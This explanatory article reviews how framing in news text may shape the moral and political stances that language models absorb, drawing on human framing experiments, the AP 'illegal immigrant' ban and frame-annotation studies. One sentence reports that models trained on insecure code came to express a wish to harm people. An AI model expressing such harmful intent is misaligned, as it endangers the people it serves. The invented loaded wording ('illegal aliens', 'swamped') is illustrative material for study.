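# How framing in news text shapes the moral stances language models absorb

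## What framing is and how a language model learns from text

Framing is the choice of which aspects of an issue to stress and which words to use for them. Psychologists, sociologists and communication scholars use the idea to explain how two accurate reports of one event can leave readers with different views of who is at fault and what should happen next. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text that include news. Their answers to questions about immigration, taxation and gun control often lean to one side, and some of that lean may come from the way journalists framed these issues in the articles used for training. This is hard to establish because a news article also carries facts, a choice of subject and the politics of its outlet, and because developers continue training a model long after it has learned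 from the news.

### What a frame contains

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) gave the definition of framing that many later studies of news text cite. A writer frames an issue by picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This favours one view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or how to remedy it. A writer can make a point salient by placing it early, repeating it or tying it to a familiar symbol.

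Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters singled out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems. They blamed the wars on communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side. A sentence can do more than one of these four things, and many sentences do none. The moral judgement is rarely separate from the rest, because a reader who accepts that the rebels caused the war is already close to condemning them.

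A news story's omissions matter as much as what it includes. According to Entman, American coverage before the 1991 Gulf War offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and left out negotiation. Every fact in such coverage could be correct. Entman thought the usual rules of objective reporting were inadequate because a journalist can follow them, include scattered facts from the other side, and still leave one frame dominant.

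### One report written three ways

An invented example helps to keep the types of framing apart. A government announces a border rule, and one reporter opens with the towns near the border:

> Shelters in the northern border towns are full. From March, people who cross the border between official posts and ask for asylum will stay in a closed centre until officers decide their claims. Last year officers refused six claims in ten. The rule covers families with children.

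Another reporter, working from the same notes, opens with the families:

> From March, families with children who cross the northern border between official posts and ask for asylum will stay in a closed centre until officers decide their claims. The same rule covers adults who travel alone. Last year officers granted four claims in ten. Shelters in the border towns are full.

A colleague keeps the order of the shelters version and changes three expressions:

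> Shelters in the northern border towns are swamped. From March, illegal aliens who cross the border between official posts and demand asylum will stay in a closed centre until officers decide their claims. Last year officers refused six claims in ten. The rule covers families with children.

Equivalence framing is the choice between logically equivalent descriptions of the same facts, such as "six in ten were refused" and "four in ten were granted". *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) traces research on it to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The paper also counts changes of scale as equivalence framing, such as giving a number per day instead of per year.

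The order of the sentences is a form of emphasis framing, which means stressing one true consideration over another. The rule looks like a response to a shortage in the shelters version, but like something the state does to children in the families version. In real news, journalists usually go further and leave out the consideration they do not stress. *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) gives the example of a large protest, which a newspaper can report as lost business, a job for the police or a move ahead of an election.

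"Swamped", "illegal aliens" and "demand" are loaded words, which signal approval or disapproval of the thing they refer to. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues contrast "illegal aliens" with "refugees", but the two terms are not quite equivalent, since "refugee" is also a legal status that many migrants lack. "Death tax" and "estate tax" make a better pair because both name the same tax. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (Nakov, Sencar and colleagues, 2021) lists "death tax" among the phrases typical of Republicans in Congress and the outlets close to them, and "estate tax" among those typical of Democrats. Sometimes there is no neutral alternative. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, gave the example of "affirmative action" and argued that once such a term becomes standard, a speaker who avoids it risks sounding ill-informed.

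Before framing the story, all three reporters had chosen to cover the rule. Nakov and colleagues separate selection (what to cover) from presentation (how to cover it). An outlet that runs a border story every day but never one about the migrants who staff hospitals is practising topic selection, even if it words each story neutrally. Framing also differs from factual error. If a reporter wrote that officers refused nine claims in ten, anyone with the ministry's records could show that this was wrong, but the records wouldn't help anyone choose between the shelters version and the families version. Slant is the overall political lean that framing, topic selection and choice of facts produce together. Studies of language models have measured slant more often than framing.

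These types are less clearly defined than the example suggests. According to Brugman, some communication scholars object that emphasis framing overlaps with agenda setting, in which heavy coverage of a subject makes the public think it important. They want the field to study equivalence framing instead, because it keeps the information constant. The reply is that logically equivalent sentences can still convey different information. A reporter who writes "granted four in ten" hints at their own position. This matters for language models because a system trained to predict text can use any hint that correlates with what a writer will write next. Dropping emphasis framing would also discard most of the evidence. In a review that Brugman co-wrote, about nine in ten of the frames in political framing experiments were emphasis frames.

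### Moral foundations

Frames also differ in the moral concerns they appeal to. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, sorts these concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and sometimes adds liberty. The families version of the border story appeals to care, while "illegal aliens" appeals to authority (they broke a rule) and loyalty (they are outsiders). Researchers have turned the foundations into lists of words that a computer can count, and Nakov and colleagues mention one news analysis toolkit that includes them. But the same foundation can support opposing sides. Fairness, for example, can support the migrant who wants an equal hearing or the applicant who waited years at an official post. Counting fairness words therefore does not reveal a moral stance, meaning a position on what is right, wrong,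 fair or harmful. Many studies use a model's position for or against a policy as a stand-in for moral stance.

### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of building a language model, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The procedure doesn't require the model to agree with the text, but the model will predict the rest of an article better if it has learned that articles about "illegal aliens" seldom end with a plea for more generous asylum law. This is a conditional association, which means how likely a judgement is when a particular word is present,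 regardless of how common either is overall.

Pretraining produces a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who must be able to write many characters. To continue a speech by Barack Obama, the base model needs some model of Obama, and to continue an argument on a web forum, it needs some model of each person arguing. Similarly, a base model trained on news from many outlets can continue both the shelters version and the families version, keeping the framing of each.

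Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model's parameters so that its replies come closer to what they want. This takes far less text than pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes for OLMo 3, a model with public training data. Pretraining used 4.05 terabytes of broadly collected text and 90 percent of the computation spent on next-word training. A second round of next-word training, on 180 gigabytes of better-filtered text, used the other 10 percent. Post-training used about 3 gigabytes of example dialogues, then 810 megabytes of data that taught the model which answers people prefer.

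Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can also resume next-word training on documents they choose, which is called continued pretraining. OLMo 3's second round of training is similar. Continued pretraining matters for studying framing because few research groups can afford to pretrain a large model from scratch, but many can train an existing one further on a few thousand articles from one side.

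### What has to hold for a frame to reach an answer

News framing can shape a model's moral stance only if some frames appear more often than others in the training corpus. If the shelters and families versions were equally common in otherwise similar contexts, the model would learn little preference for either.

A model also has to learn the frames during training. Entman warned that a frame found in a text does not necessarily influence its audience, because salience depends on the reader's existing beliefs as well as on the text. A similar caution applies to models, because a frame that a researcher can easily identify may make almost no difference to predicting the next word.

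Whatever the model learned then has to persist through post-training, when developers may teach the assistant to present both sides of a dispute or to avoid taking a side. Marks and colleagues give some reason to expect that it will. They argue that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can already produce, and they cite evidence that a base model's internal features generally keep their meaning afterwards. If so, associations learned from news remain in the finished assistant whether or not it expresses them. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

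Finally, the frame has to show in the model's answers. It may appear as an outright position or, less visibly, in which consideration the model puts first.

Ceron and colleagues found that the political positions in training documents correlate strongly with those that models express. The match is already present in most base models and persists through post-training. This is what one would expect if the links hold, but it is only a correlation. The study also labels documents only by the side they take. A document can support a strict border policy through its framing, the facts it reports or plain assertion, and the labels do not separate these.

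The user's wording also affects a model's answers, which makes them harder to interpret. *Framing the Narrative*, a 2026 study of how models respond to politically worded questions, found that contested terms in a question shift the stance of the reply even when the substance of the question stays the same. A model that writes "illegal aliens" after a user has done so may only be repeating the user's term.

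### Recognising, imitating and favouring a frame

Saying that a model has absorbed a frame can therefore mean three things. The model may recognise the frame, replying that the wording is hostile to migrants when given the "illegal aliens" version of the border story. It may imitate the frame when prompted, continuing in the same vocabulary when given the opening sentence or asked for a column in the style of a particular tabloid. Or it may favour the frame by default, starting with the swamped towns when a user asks in plain words what the new rule does.

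Only the default is anything like a moral stance of the model's own. Predicting text well requires the other two abilities for every common frame in the corpus, so mastering them would make a model a better predictor without making it more partisan. A base model's default is not clear, since a plain question might be the start of an exam paper, an interview or a comment thread. Post-training makes the model respond as a regular speaker, which gives it a default that researchers can measure.

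An idea from Marks and colleagues may explain how a frame moves from the repertoire into the default. They suggest thinking of each training example as evidence about what sort of character would produce it. They use this to explain why models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. By the same reasoning, training an assistant on replies that contain "illegal aliens" should make it more like a person who uses that term, and give it some of that person's other views. This reasoning applies less strongly to news articles, because the assistant is not the one speaking in them. Text about an assistant can change its behaviour without including examples of that behaviour. After training on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, one model responded in German when told to be Pangolin. But border coverage is not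 about the assistant, so it would take separate evidence to show that the assistant adopts newspapers' descriptions of migrants as its own.

Recognising a frame and removing it are separate abilities. *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) tested both on a larger set of examples like the border one. A language model rewrote each of 60 English news articles in nine ways, changing the evaluative words, the grammatical prominence of the people involved or the order of the information, each at three strengths. A list of six to ten facts per article stayed fixed. Three other models then diagnosed the framing in each of the 540 rewritten articles and used their own diagnosis to rewrite the article with as little framing as possible. They kept the facts fairly well, scoring about 0.84 out of 1, but undid only 4.4 to 6.8 percent of the recorded changes. Even when they had correctly named both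 the type of framing and its direction, they undid only 7.1 percent of the changes (75 of 1,052).

Some of those correct diagnoses may have been luck. Kimi-K2.6, the best of the three models at naming the frame, got type and direction right in 31 percent of cases, but it also reported framing in three quarters of the unaltered articles. All three models detected loaded words most easily and had the least success in undoing a change of order, which is the main difference between the shelters and families versions.

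## What framing does to human readers

Most of the evidence that framing changes readers' moral and political views comes from experiments. Researchers typically assign participants at random to read different versions of a text and then ask everyone the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any reliable difference between their answers comes from the text. But participants usually read one version once and answer within minutes. People who follow the news see many articles over many years, often from outlets they chose, so the results may not carry over to them.

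### Lives saved and lives lost

Tversky and Kahneman published the most famous test of equivalence framing in 1981. They asked students to imagine that an unusual disease was likely to kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Other students chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Among students who read about lives saved, 72 percent chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent of those who read about deaths, according to Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021) in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*.

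Both programmes save 200 people on average, and a person could rationally prefer either the certainty or the gamble, but it is puzzling that the wording should decide which. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. If v(n) is the value a person places on saving n lives, then v(200) is more than a third of v(600), so saving 200 people for certain looks better than a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also counts for a little less, so 400 certain deaths look worse than a two-thirds chance of 600.

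The effect has replicated well, though at a smaller size. Psychologists often measure such effects with Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, and by convention call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) gave the problem to 6,344 people in 36 samples and found a d of 0.62, a little over half the original effect. *Online panels in social science research* reports that about a quarter of the workers in one online sample had seen the problem before, and that this made no difference to the size of the effect.

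Rachev and colleagues collected answers to the problem from 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020, when the pandemic had put people in a situation like the one it describes. The framing effect was larger than in Klein's samples, and larger among people who reported more stress or more worry about the virus. Participants came through social media and nearly three quarters were women, so the difference from Klein's samples may partly reflect who answered.

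Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, got a different result with 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. He recast the problem as a choice about loosening a state's pandemic rules. The certain option was only about five percentage points more popular when he described it as saving lives, a gap that chance could explain. Most of the 11 other pandemic estimates he collected were at least as large as Klein's, so his result is the outlier. One reason may be that he described the certain option as saving "200 of those 600 people", which makes it easier to see that the other 400 would die. Gaines doubts that this explains much, because his respondents' answers differed most from those in the original study in the version about deaths.

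The psychologist David Mandel had raised the related objection that the original effect came from imprecise wording, since "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this in *Exactly* and found that the effect persisted with precise wording.

Still, the disease problem measures people's taste for risk and is unlikely to change their view on whether saving lives is good. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to measuring moral stance. It pools 146 experiments in which people made moral judgements about outcomes described in positive or negative terms. The average effect size (d) was 0.50 when each person read only one version. The paper also reports signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with clear effects were more likely to be published, so the true average is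 probably lower.

### Welfare, the Klan and urban growth

Political framing experiments use less closely matched wordings. In *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending*, Kenneth Rasinski (1989) analysed a large American survey that randomly assigned respondents to a question about spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor". Around a fifth to a quarter of those asked about welfare thought the country spent too little on it, compared with more than 60 percent of those asked about assistance to the poor. This is one of the largest wording effects on record, but the phrases are not strict synonyms. "Welfare" brings to mind particular government programmes, and someone can dislike those programmes and want more help for the poor without contradiction.

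Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, studied emphasis framing in real news. Two local television stations had covered the same Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One story emphasized the Klan's right to speak, and the other emphasized the threat of disorder. Students who watched the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan's rallies and speeches, by somewhat more than half a point on a seven-point scale. The broadcasts also differed in their pictures and interviews, so the researchers ran a follow-up with written articles, which they could match more closely, and again found that the frame affected tolerance.

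In both experiments, each participant saw only one side. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) gave people various mixtures of frames for and against a proposal to limit urban growth. Other people had first rated how persuasive each frame was. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the proposal, and economic cost was a strong argument against it. A weaker argument against it was that voters lacked the competence to decide the matter. Strong frames moved opinion, and two opposing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. A weak frame had little effect even when repeated, and when it appeared against a strong one, it could push people further towards the strong frame's side.

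*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 political framing experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in studies where participants met competing frames, which is closer to how people follow a public dispute. Effects on behaviour were negligible. Rachev and colleagues also found no link between the framing effect and how well people said they complied with pandemic safety measures.

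Even the medium-sized effects may not all come from framing. A story that stresses disorder at a rally usually also gives viewers facts about the disorder. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper, *Can Citizens Be Framed?*, that the information in such texts changes opinions more than the emphasis does. If they are right, many emphasis-framing experiments partly measure what people learn from new facts.

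### The Associated Press ban on "illegal immigrant"

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports many American outlets reprint, stopped using the term "illegal immigrant", which it had recommended until then. Define American, an advocacy group, says it and its partners had petitioned for the change. Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, used the ban to study how the wording of news affects people outside a laboratory.

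A simple comparison of opinion before and after 2013 would prove little, because much else was changing. But some outlets depended on AP copy far more than others, so the ban altered the language in some places more than elsewhere. If readers in those places then changed their views more than readers in other places, while the two had moved together before 2013, the ban is a plausible cause. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. In simplified form, the model is:

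> support for a policy = β × (after the ban × local reliance on the AP) + county effect + year effect + controls

The county effect controls for lasting differences between places, and the year effect controls for national changes. β measures any extra change in the places that relied more on the AP.

Djourelova measured that reliance by counting articles that credited the AP. Because outlets often reprint AP text without saying so, Djourelova also counted articles whose headline and opening paragraph shared more than half their text with an AP report from the day before. Even among articles with nearly identical openings, no more than 60 percent credited the AP.

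The ban changed little else in the AP's reporting, so Djourelova's study isolates vocabulary better than most studies of real news do. The volume and tone of the agency's immigration coverage stayed steady. Djourelova also scored how closely the language, excluding the banned term and its substitutes, resembled that of Republicans or Democrats in Congress, and this score did not change after the ban.

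Among articles that mentioned immigrants, the share using "illegal immigrant" fell by 7.2 percentage points more at outlets with above-median reliance on the AP than at other outlets. Newspapers of every political leaning used the term less in the text they took from the AP. Only the most left-leaning quarter appear to have cut it from their own articles too, and the evidence for that is weak. The change at right-leaning papers therefore came from the text they reprinted, not a new house style.

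Djourelova measured opinion using about 192,000 responses to a large election survey, from 2,143 counties between 2010 and 2017. She estimated each county's reliance on AP from the newspapers that circulated there. After the ban, a county one standard deviation higher in AP reliance had 0.8 percentage points lower support for increasing border security. *The power of word choice* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, puts this at roughly 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. On an index of all the survey's immigration questions, the shift was about one hundredth of a standard deviation.

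That effect is tiny compared with the laboratory effects, but it came from a very small change in what people read. Djourelova also estimated that each percentage-point fall in the term's share of local articles about immigrants lowered support for border security by 0.45 points. Together, the two estimates imply that one standard deviation more AP reliance removed the term from fewer than two in a hundred of these articles, which makes 0.8 points a surprisingly large response. The calculation assumes that the ban affected opinion only through how often the term appeared. When Djourelova compared local use of the term with local opinion directly, with the same controls, she found no relationship. That comparison is not a fair test of the ban, because outlets may change their language for many reasons, including local opinion. Still, the direction of the effect is better established than its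 size for a given change in the term's use.

Several checks support the result. High-reliance and low-reliance counties were not diverging before the ban. The effect on support for border security was unclear in 2013 but visible in 2014, 2016 and 2017. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that kept the term until 2014 and then changed less abruptly, had no such effect. Views on nine other issues, including abortion, gay marriage, affirmative action and taxes, did not shift either.

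The shift was concentrated among people who called themselves moderates and had less contact with immigrants. Support also fell for letting police question suspected unauthorised immigrants, fining their employers and denying them public services. Opposition to granting them legal status did not clearly change in any year, and neither did voting. Some of the survey questions used the words "illegal immigrants" throughout, so people in every county encountered the label as they answered.

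Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes towards immigrants also improved in places with more Facebook connections to the counties that the ban affected most. People who got political information from social media were more affected. Firsin suggests that the effect probably came through the change of attitudes in the connected counties. This is not an independent test, since it relies on the same ban. But if attitudes did spread this way, attitudes in Djourelova's comparison counties also shifted a little, and her estimate of the ban's effect is probably too low.

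### Which part of the wording mattered

The AP's reporters mostly stopped mentioning legal status directly, rather than simply swapping one label for another. In the terms used for the border story, this is closer to emphasis framing than to a choice between synonyms. Djourelova's summary of six earlier survey studies suggests that this distinction matters. The table shows how much hostile or restrictive views changed when participants read the milder wording instead of the harsher one.

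| Milder wording | Harsher wording | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *Legal status kept* | | |
| undocumented workers | illegal aliens | −10.6% |
| undocumented immigrants | illegal immigrants | −9.1% |
| undocumented immigrant | illegal immigrant | −8.1% |
| undocumented immigrants | illegal immigrants | no effect |
| undocumented or unauthorized immigrant | illegal immigrant | no effect |
| illegal or undocumented immigrant | illegal alien | +12.7% |
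| *Emphasis changed* | | |
| immigrants | illegal immigrants | −29.1% |
| opportunity to become citizen | amnesty | −17.8% |
| Latino immigrants | undocumented Latino immigrants | −6.3% |

Swapping one label for another that still referred to legal status had modest and unreliable effects, and in one case the milder wording made views harsher. Dropping "illegal" altogether had the largest effect, but it also changed who the question was about. "Immigrants" includes millions of people with visas or citizenship, and someone can feel warmer towards that larger group without being swayed by a frame.

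### How a frame changes a reader's mind

Chong and Druckman describe an attitude as a weighted sum. A reader of the border story has several considerations, such as crowded shelters and detained children. Each has a value v, which says how far it counts for or against the rule, and a weight w, which says how much it matters:

> attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

One proposed route is accessibility. A story about shelters brings crowding to mind, so the reader considers it when answering a question soon afterwards. This effect should fade as the reader forgets the story. A second route is applicability, in which the reader comes to see crowding as relevant and gives it more weight. A third is belief change, in which the story alters a value or adds a new consideration, for instance by reporting that the rule covers families.

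Nelson, Clawson and Oxley tested accessibility in their follow-up by timing how quickly participants responded to words connected with each frame. The frames made no clear difference to speed, but they did change how important participants thought public order was. This suggests that frames change how much weight people give a value, rather than briefly reminding them of it. The AP study cannot settle the matter because, although its effects lasted for years, the new wording also stayed in the newspapers for years, and constant reminders could produce the same pattern as a lasting change of belief.

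Trust in the source can matter as much as the frame. Druckman (2001), in *On the Limits of Framing Effects*, attributed the same statements about aid to the poor either to Colin Powell, a respected general, or to the talk-show host Jerry Springer. The framing changed opinion only when the statements were attributed to Powell. Strong prior views also limit the effect, which fits the AP result appearing mostly among moderates.

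Of these psychological effects, belief change most closely matches what happens in a language model's training, since both leave a lasting association between a subject and what people say about it. Accessibility has no obvious counterpart in training. A person who has just read about shelters is briefly more likely to think of them, whereas what a model learns in training lasts. The closest parallel in a model is the influence of the user's wording, which comes after training. Applicability, the judgement that a consideration deserves weight, has no clear counterpart either, although a model can learn that writers usually bring up crowding when they discuss the border.

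Distrust is harder to match with something in language models. A reader can dismiss a tabloid, but next-word training has no step for dismissing a source, although the model may learn to imitate the tabloid's frame without favouring it. When pretraining begins, the model has no political identity to defend, so it has nothing like a partisan's resistance. In continued pretraining, associations from earlier text could slow the learning of new ones, but not because the model has a motive to disagree.

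Language models are also trained on rival frames, because a corpus usually contains both sides, but the frames would compete differently than they do in human readers. Chong and Druckman's participants responded more to how strong a frame was than to how often they saw it. In next-word training, each repetition of a weak frame raises its probability in similar contexts.

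## How frames and loaded words are identified in news text

Psychologists who run framing experiments write the frames themselves, so they know which version each participant read. No such record exists for the millions of news articles in a training corpus, so researchers who want to count the frames there must first define each one closely enough that two people who read the same article will usually give it the same label. Annotators agree fairly well on which consideration an article stresses, but much less on which judgement that emphasis supports.

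### The Policy Frames Codebook

Social scientists used to write a new list of frames for each issue, which made it hard to compare coverage of, say, immigration and smoking. In 2014 the political scientist Amber Boydstun and colleagues proposed the Policy Frames Codebook, instructions for labelling text with 15 dimensions broad enough for any policy issue. Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015), in *The Media Frames Corpus*, applied it to about 16,000 American news articles. The table shortens their definitions and adds invented examples from the border story.

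| Dimension | What it covers | In the border story |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | costs, benefits and other financial effects | what the closed centre costs |
| Capacity and resources | whether there is enough space, money or staff | the shelters are full |
| Morality | religious or ethical implications | a duty to take in strangers |
| Fairness and equality | how rights, duties and resources are shared out | people who waited at an official post |
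| Legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence | rights, freedoms and legal authority | whether the state may detain children |
| Policy prescription and evaluation | particular policies and whether they work | whether the rule will reduce crossings |
| Crime and punishment | laws, their enforcement and its effects | penalties for crossing between posts |
| Security and defence | threats to a person, community or nation | people who enter without checks |
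| Health and safety | health care, sanitation and public safety | illness in crowded shelters |
| Quality of life | wealth, happiness and well-being | a child's day in the closed centre |
| Cultural identity | a group's traditions, customs and values | the newcomers' language and religion |
| Public opinion | attitudes and polls | a poll on the rule |
| Political | parties, lobbying and elections | a minister looking for votes |
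| External regulation and reputation | foreign policy and standing abroad | a neighbouring country's protest |
| Other | anything that fits none of these | |

The main label would probably be "capacity and resources" for the shelters version of the story, and "quality of life" or "fairness and equality" for the families version. The version with "swamped" and "illegal aliens" would get the same main label as the shelters version because it stresses the same consideration. The codebook therefore captures emphasis framing but largely misses loaded vocabulary. Card and colleagues mention equivalence framing only in a footnote, as a separate use of the term. The "morality" label is also much narrower than moral stance. A reporter can turn readers against the rule by describing a child's day in the closed centre, and the article may not get that label.

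### Agreement in the Media Frames Corpus

Card and colleagues took articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage from 13 newspapers, mostly from 1990 to 2012. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025) reports that later versions of the corpus add gun control, the death penalty and climate change. Nineteen undergraduates did the original labelling. As Card and colleagues explain in a supplement, the students did not see an article's source, author or date, so an outlet's reputation could not guide them. They also saw only about the first 225 words, so the labels for longer articles describe only their openings.

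A student highlighted every passage that suggested one of the dimensions, labelled it, and chose a primary frame for the whole article. At first, most articles had only one annotator. Later, at least two students read nearly every article, and the researchers told the students how often they agreed. In the final stage, pairs also met to settle their disagreements over the primary frame.

Two people who label at random will sometimes agree, so researchers correct for chance. Card and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

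> α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Daffara and colleagues report that alpha for the primary frame never went above 0.70. For the highlighted passages, it averaged 0.08 on same-sex marriage, 0.23 on smoking and, after the instructions had improved, 0.20 on immigration. Card and colleagues consider this measure too harsh for highlighted passages, because the score drops when students highlight the same idea but start or stop at different words. But some of the disagreements were about meaning. Two students who labelled a Denver Post editorial agreed about which parts were economic, but one read its opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion. Card and colleagues regard many such differences as legitimate readings of the same text and kept them in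 the data.

They also report an alpha of 0.78 after discussion, but this figure overstates agreement. When one pair of annotators disagreed on an article, it went to a second pair, who could see the original choices. If the first pair had agreed from the start, their label counted for both pairs.

Agreement figures from different studies are hard to compare because they can depend heavily on the measure used. In *A Study on Scaling Up Multilingual News Framing Analysis* (Akter and Anastasopoulos, 2024), about 80 graduate students collected and labelled 17,520 sentences using the same 15 dimensions. Their agreement was 0.61 by Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, but 0.10 by Krippendorff's alpha.

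### How well language models assign the labels

Trained annotators are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to label text. They often score the models' labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct labels that the model finds) on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Multi-Modal Framing Analysis of News*, Arora, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested Mistral-7B, a small open model, on more than 32,000 articles from the Media Frames Corpus. It scored 0.50 overall, with its highest score on legality (0.66), its lowest on fairness (0.28), and 0.41 on morality. In about five out of six cases where the model applied the fairness label, the human annotators had not. Arora and colleagues point out that the model got at least one label right in 95.7 percent of articles, but this is easy to do. If the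 annotators had chosen three of the 15 labels, a program that picked four at random would match at least one of them 64 percent of the time.

The Media Frames Corpus has been public since 2015, so a model may have seen its labels during training. Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Computational frame analysis revisited*, avoided this problem by writing a new codebook of seven frames for American coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak. Two of the researchers labelled 100 articles, discussed their differences and relabelled the articles, and their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.57 to 0.84. Claude Sonnet 4, given written instructions but no training examples, reached 0.63 against the final labels, slightly above the researchers' agreement before their discussion. Because the two researchers had also written the codebook, an outsider might not have reached 0.84.

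Claude's scores varied greatly by frame. It scored 0.95 on racial disparities and the debate over the name "monkeypox", which articles usually discuss in recognisable words. It scored 0.42 on epidemic preparedness and 0.51 on two other frames, and the researchers had also struggled with these three at first. But Claude also did poorly on sexual stigma (0.47), which the researchers had agreed on reasonably well from the start.

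Mistral-7B and Claude Sonnet 4 are both well behind today's best models, and newer ones may do better. But a stronger model will not settle what a category means when careful readers understand it differently. Daffara and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It was more accurate on those of the 15 dimensions where the American annotators had agreed more, though it had not been trained on their labels. Reader disagreement is not the only obstacle, because the models in Liu's test usually failed to name the framing correctly even though Liu judged them against a record of the changes, not against human labels.

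Some published scores also leave out the hardest part of classifying a real corpus, which is recognising the text that contains no frame. Jumle (2026), in *Clash of the models*, trained five small classifiers on web pages about two Swiss referendums, and their best F1 scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.75. A human coder had found no frame in 68 percent of the 2,959 paragraphs. Jumle removed these, along with the morality frame, which appeared in only 14 paragraphs. The scores therefore measure how well the classifiers tell four frames apart in paragraphs that a person has already judged to contain one.

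### American categories in Brazilian news

Daffara and colleagues tested whether the 15 dimensions work outside the United States. Two master's students, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, labelled 300 political and economic articles from a Brazilian news site. After discussion their alpha was 0.78, higher than in the American corpus, and they put only 13 percent of articles under "other". These figures may overstate how well the codebook fits Brazilian news, because when nothing more specific suited a Brazilian issue, the annotators often used general labels such as "economic", which are easier to agree on.

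Annotators' local knowledge also affected which frame they chose. One article reported that the government would announce an increase in student grants, or *bolsas* in Portuguese. The Brazilian annotator knew that access to grants was a major issue and chose "policy prescription and evaluation". The Portuguese annotator connected the word with the stock exchange, the *bolsa de valores*, and chose "economic".

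Neither annotator used the label "cultural identity". Daffara and colleagues suggest that it is specific to American arguments about immigration and guns. But the subject of the articles may matter more than the country. When Akter and Anastasopoulos had native speakers label ten Brazilian articles about immigration and same-sex marriage, "cultural identity" was the most common label. The sample is very small, but it shows that the category can apply to Brazilian news.

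A classifier trained on the American corpus transferred less well to Brazilian news than the categories did, scoring an F1 of 0.68 on American articles and 0.48 on Brazilian ones. GPT-4o, which had only the written guidelines, scored 0.46 on the American articles and 0.50 on the Brazilian ones. The trained classifier had presumably learned how American journalists write about six particular issues, which helped it less with Brazilian articles.

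### The same frame on both sides

These labels would seldom show which side an article favours, even if every label were correct. Card and colleagues did not intend them to, and object to treating framing as positive or negative sentiment, because supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may both try to present it as a question of law, or of ethics. Some of the mpox frames include both sides by definition. For example, "Epidemic preparedness" covers both calls for aggressive public health measures and resistance to them.

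*Weakly Supervised Learning of Nuanced Frames for Analyzing Polarization in News Media* (Roy and Goldwasser, 2020) gives an example of two articles on immigration that both use the economic frame. One, from the left-wing site Alternet, describes undocumented workers who earn less than the minimum wage. The other, from the right-wing site Breitbart, blames immigration for the stagnant wages of Americans.

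Roy and Goldwasser collected 21,645 articles on abortion, immigration and gun control from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. For each framing dimension in the Media Frames Corpus, they took the most typical words and ranked them by their importance on each side. The two rankings were very similar, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.94. When they ranked two-word and three-word phrases instead, such as "minimum wage", the correlations fell to between 0.25 and 0.40. Some of that fall is probably noise, because longer phrases are rarer and their ranks less stable. But the phrases were better than single words at predicting whether an article came from the left or the right, raising the F1 score from 0.75 to 0.81 for abortion, though only from 0.71 to 0.72 for gun control.

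Splitting a broad frame can have the same effect. Daffara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Julia Mendelsohn and colleagues, in which the "cultural identity" frame was only slightly more common in liberal writing about immigration. When the researchers split it in two, presenting immigrants as a source of diversity was clearly liberal, and presenting them as a threat to national cohesion was clearly conservative. But such specific categories are of little use for other issues.

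### Partisan phrases

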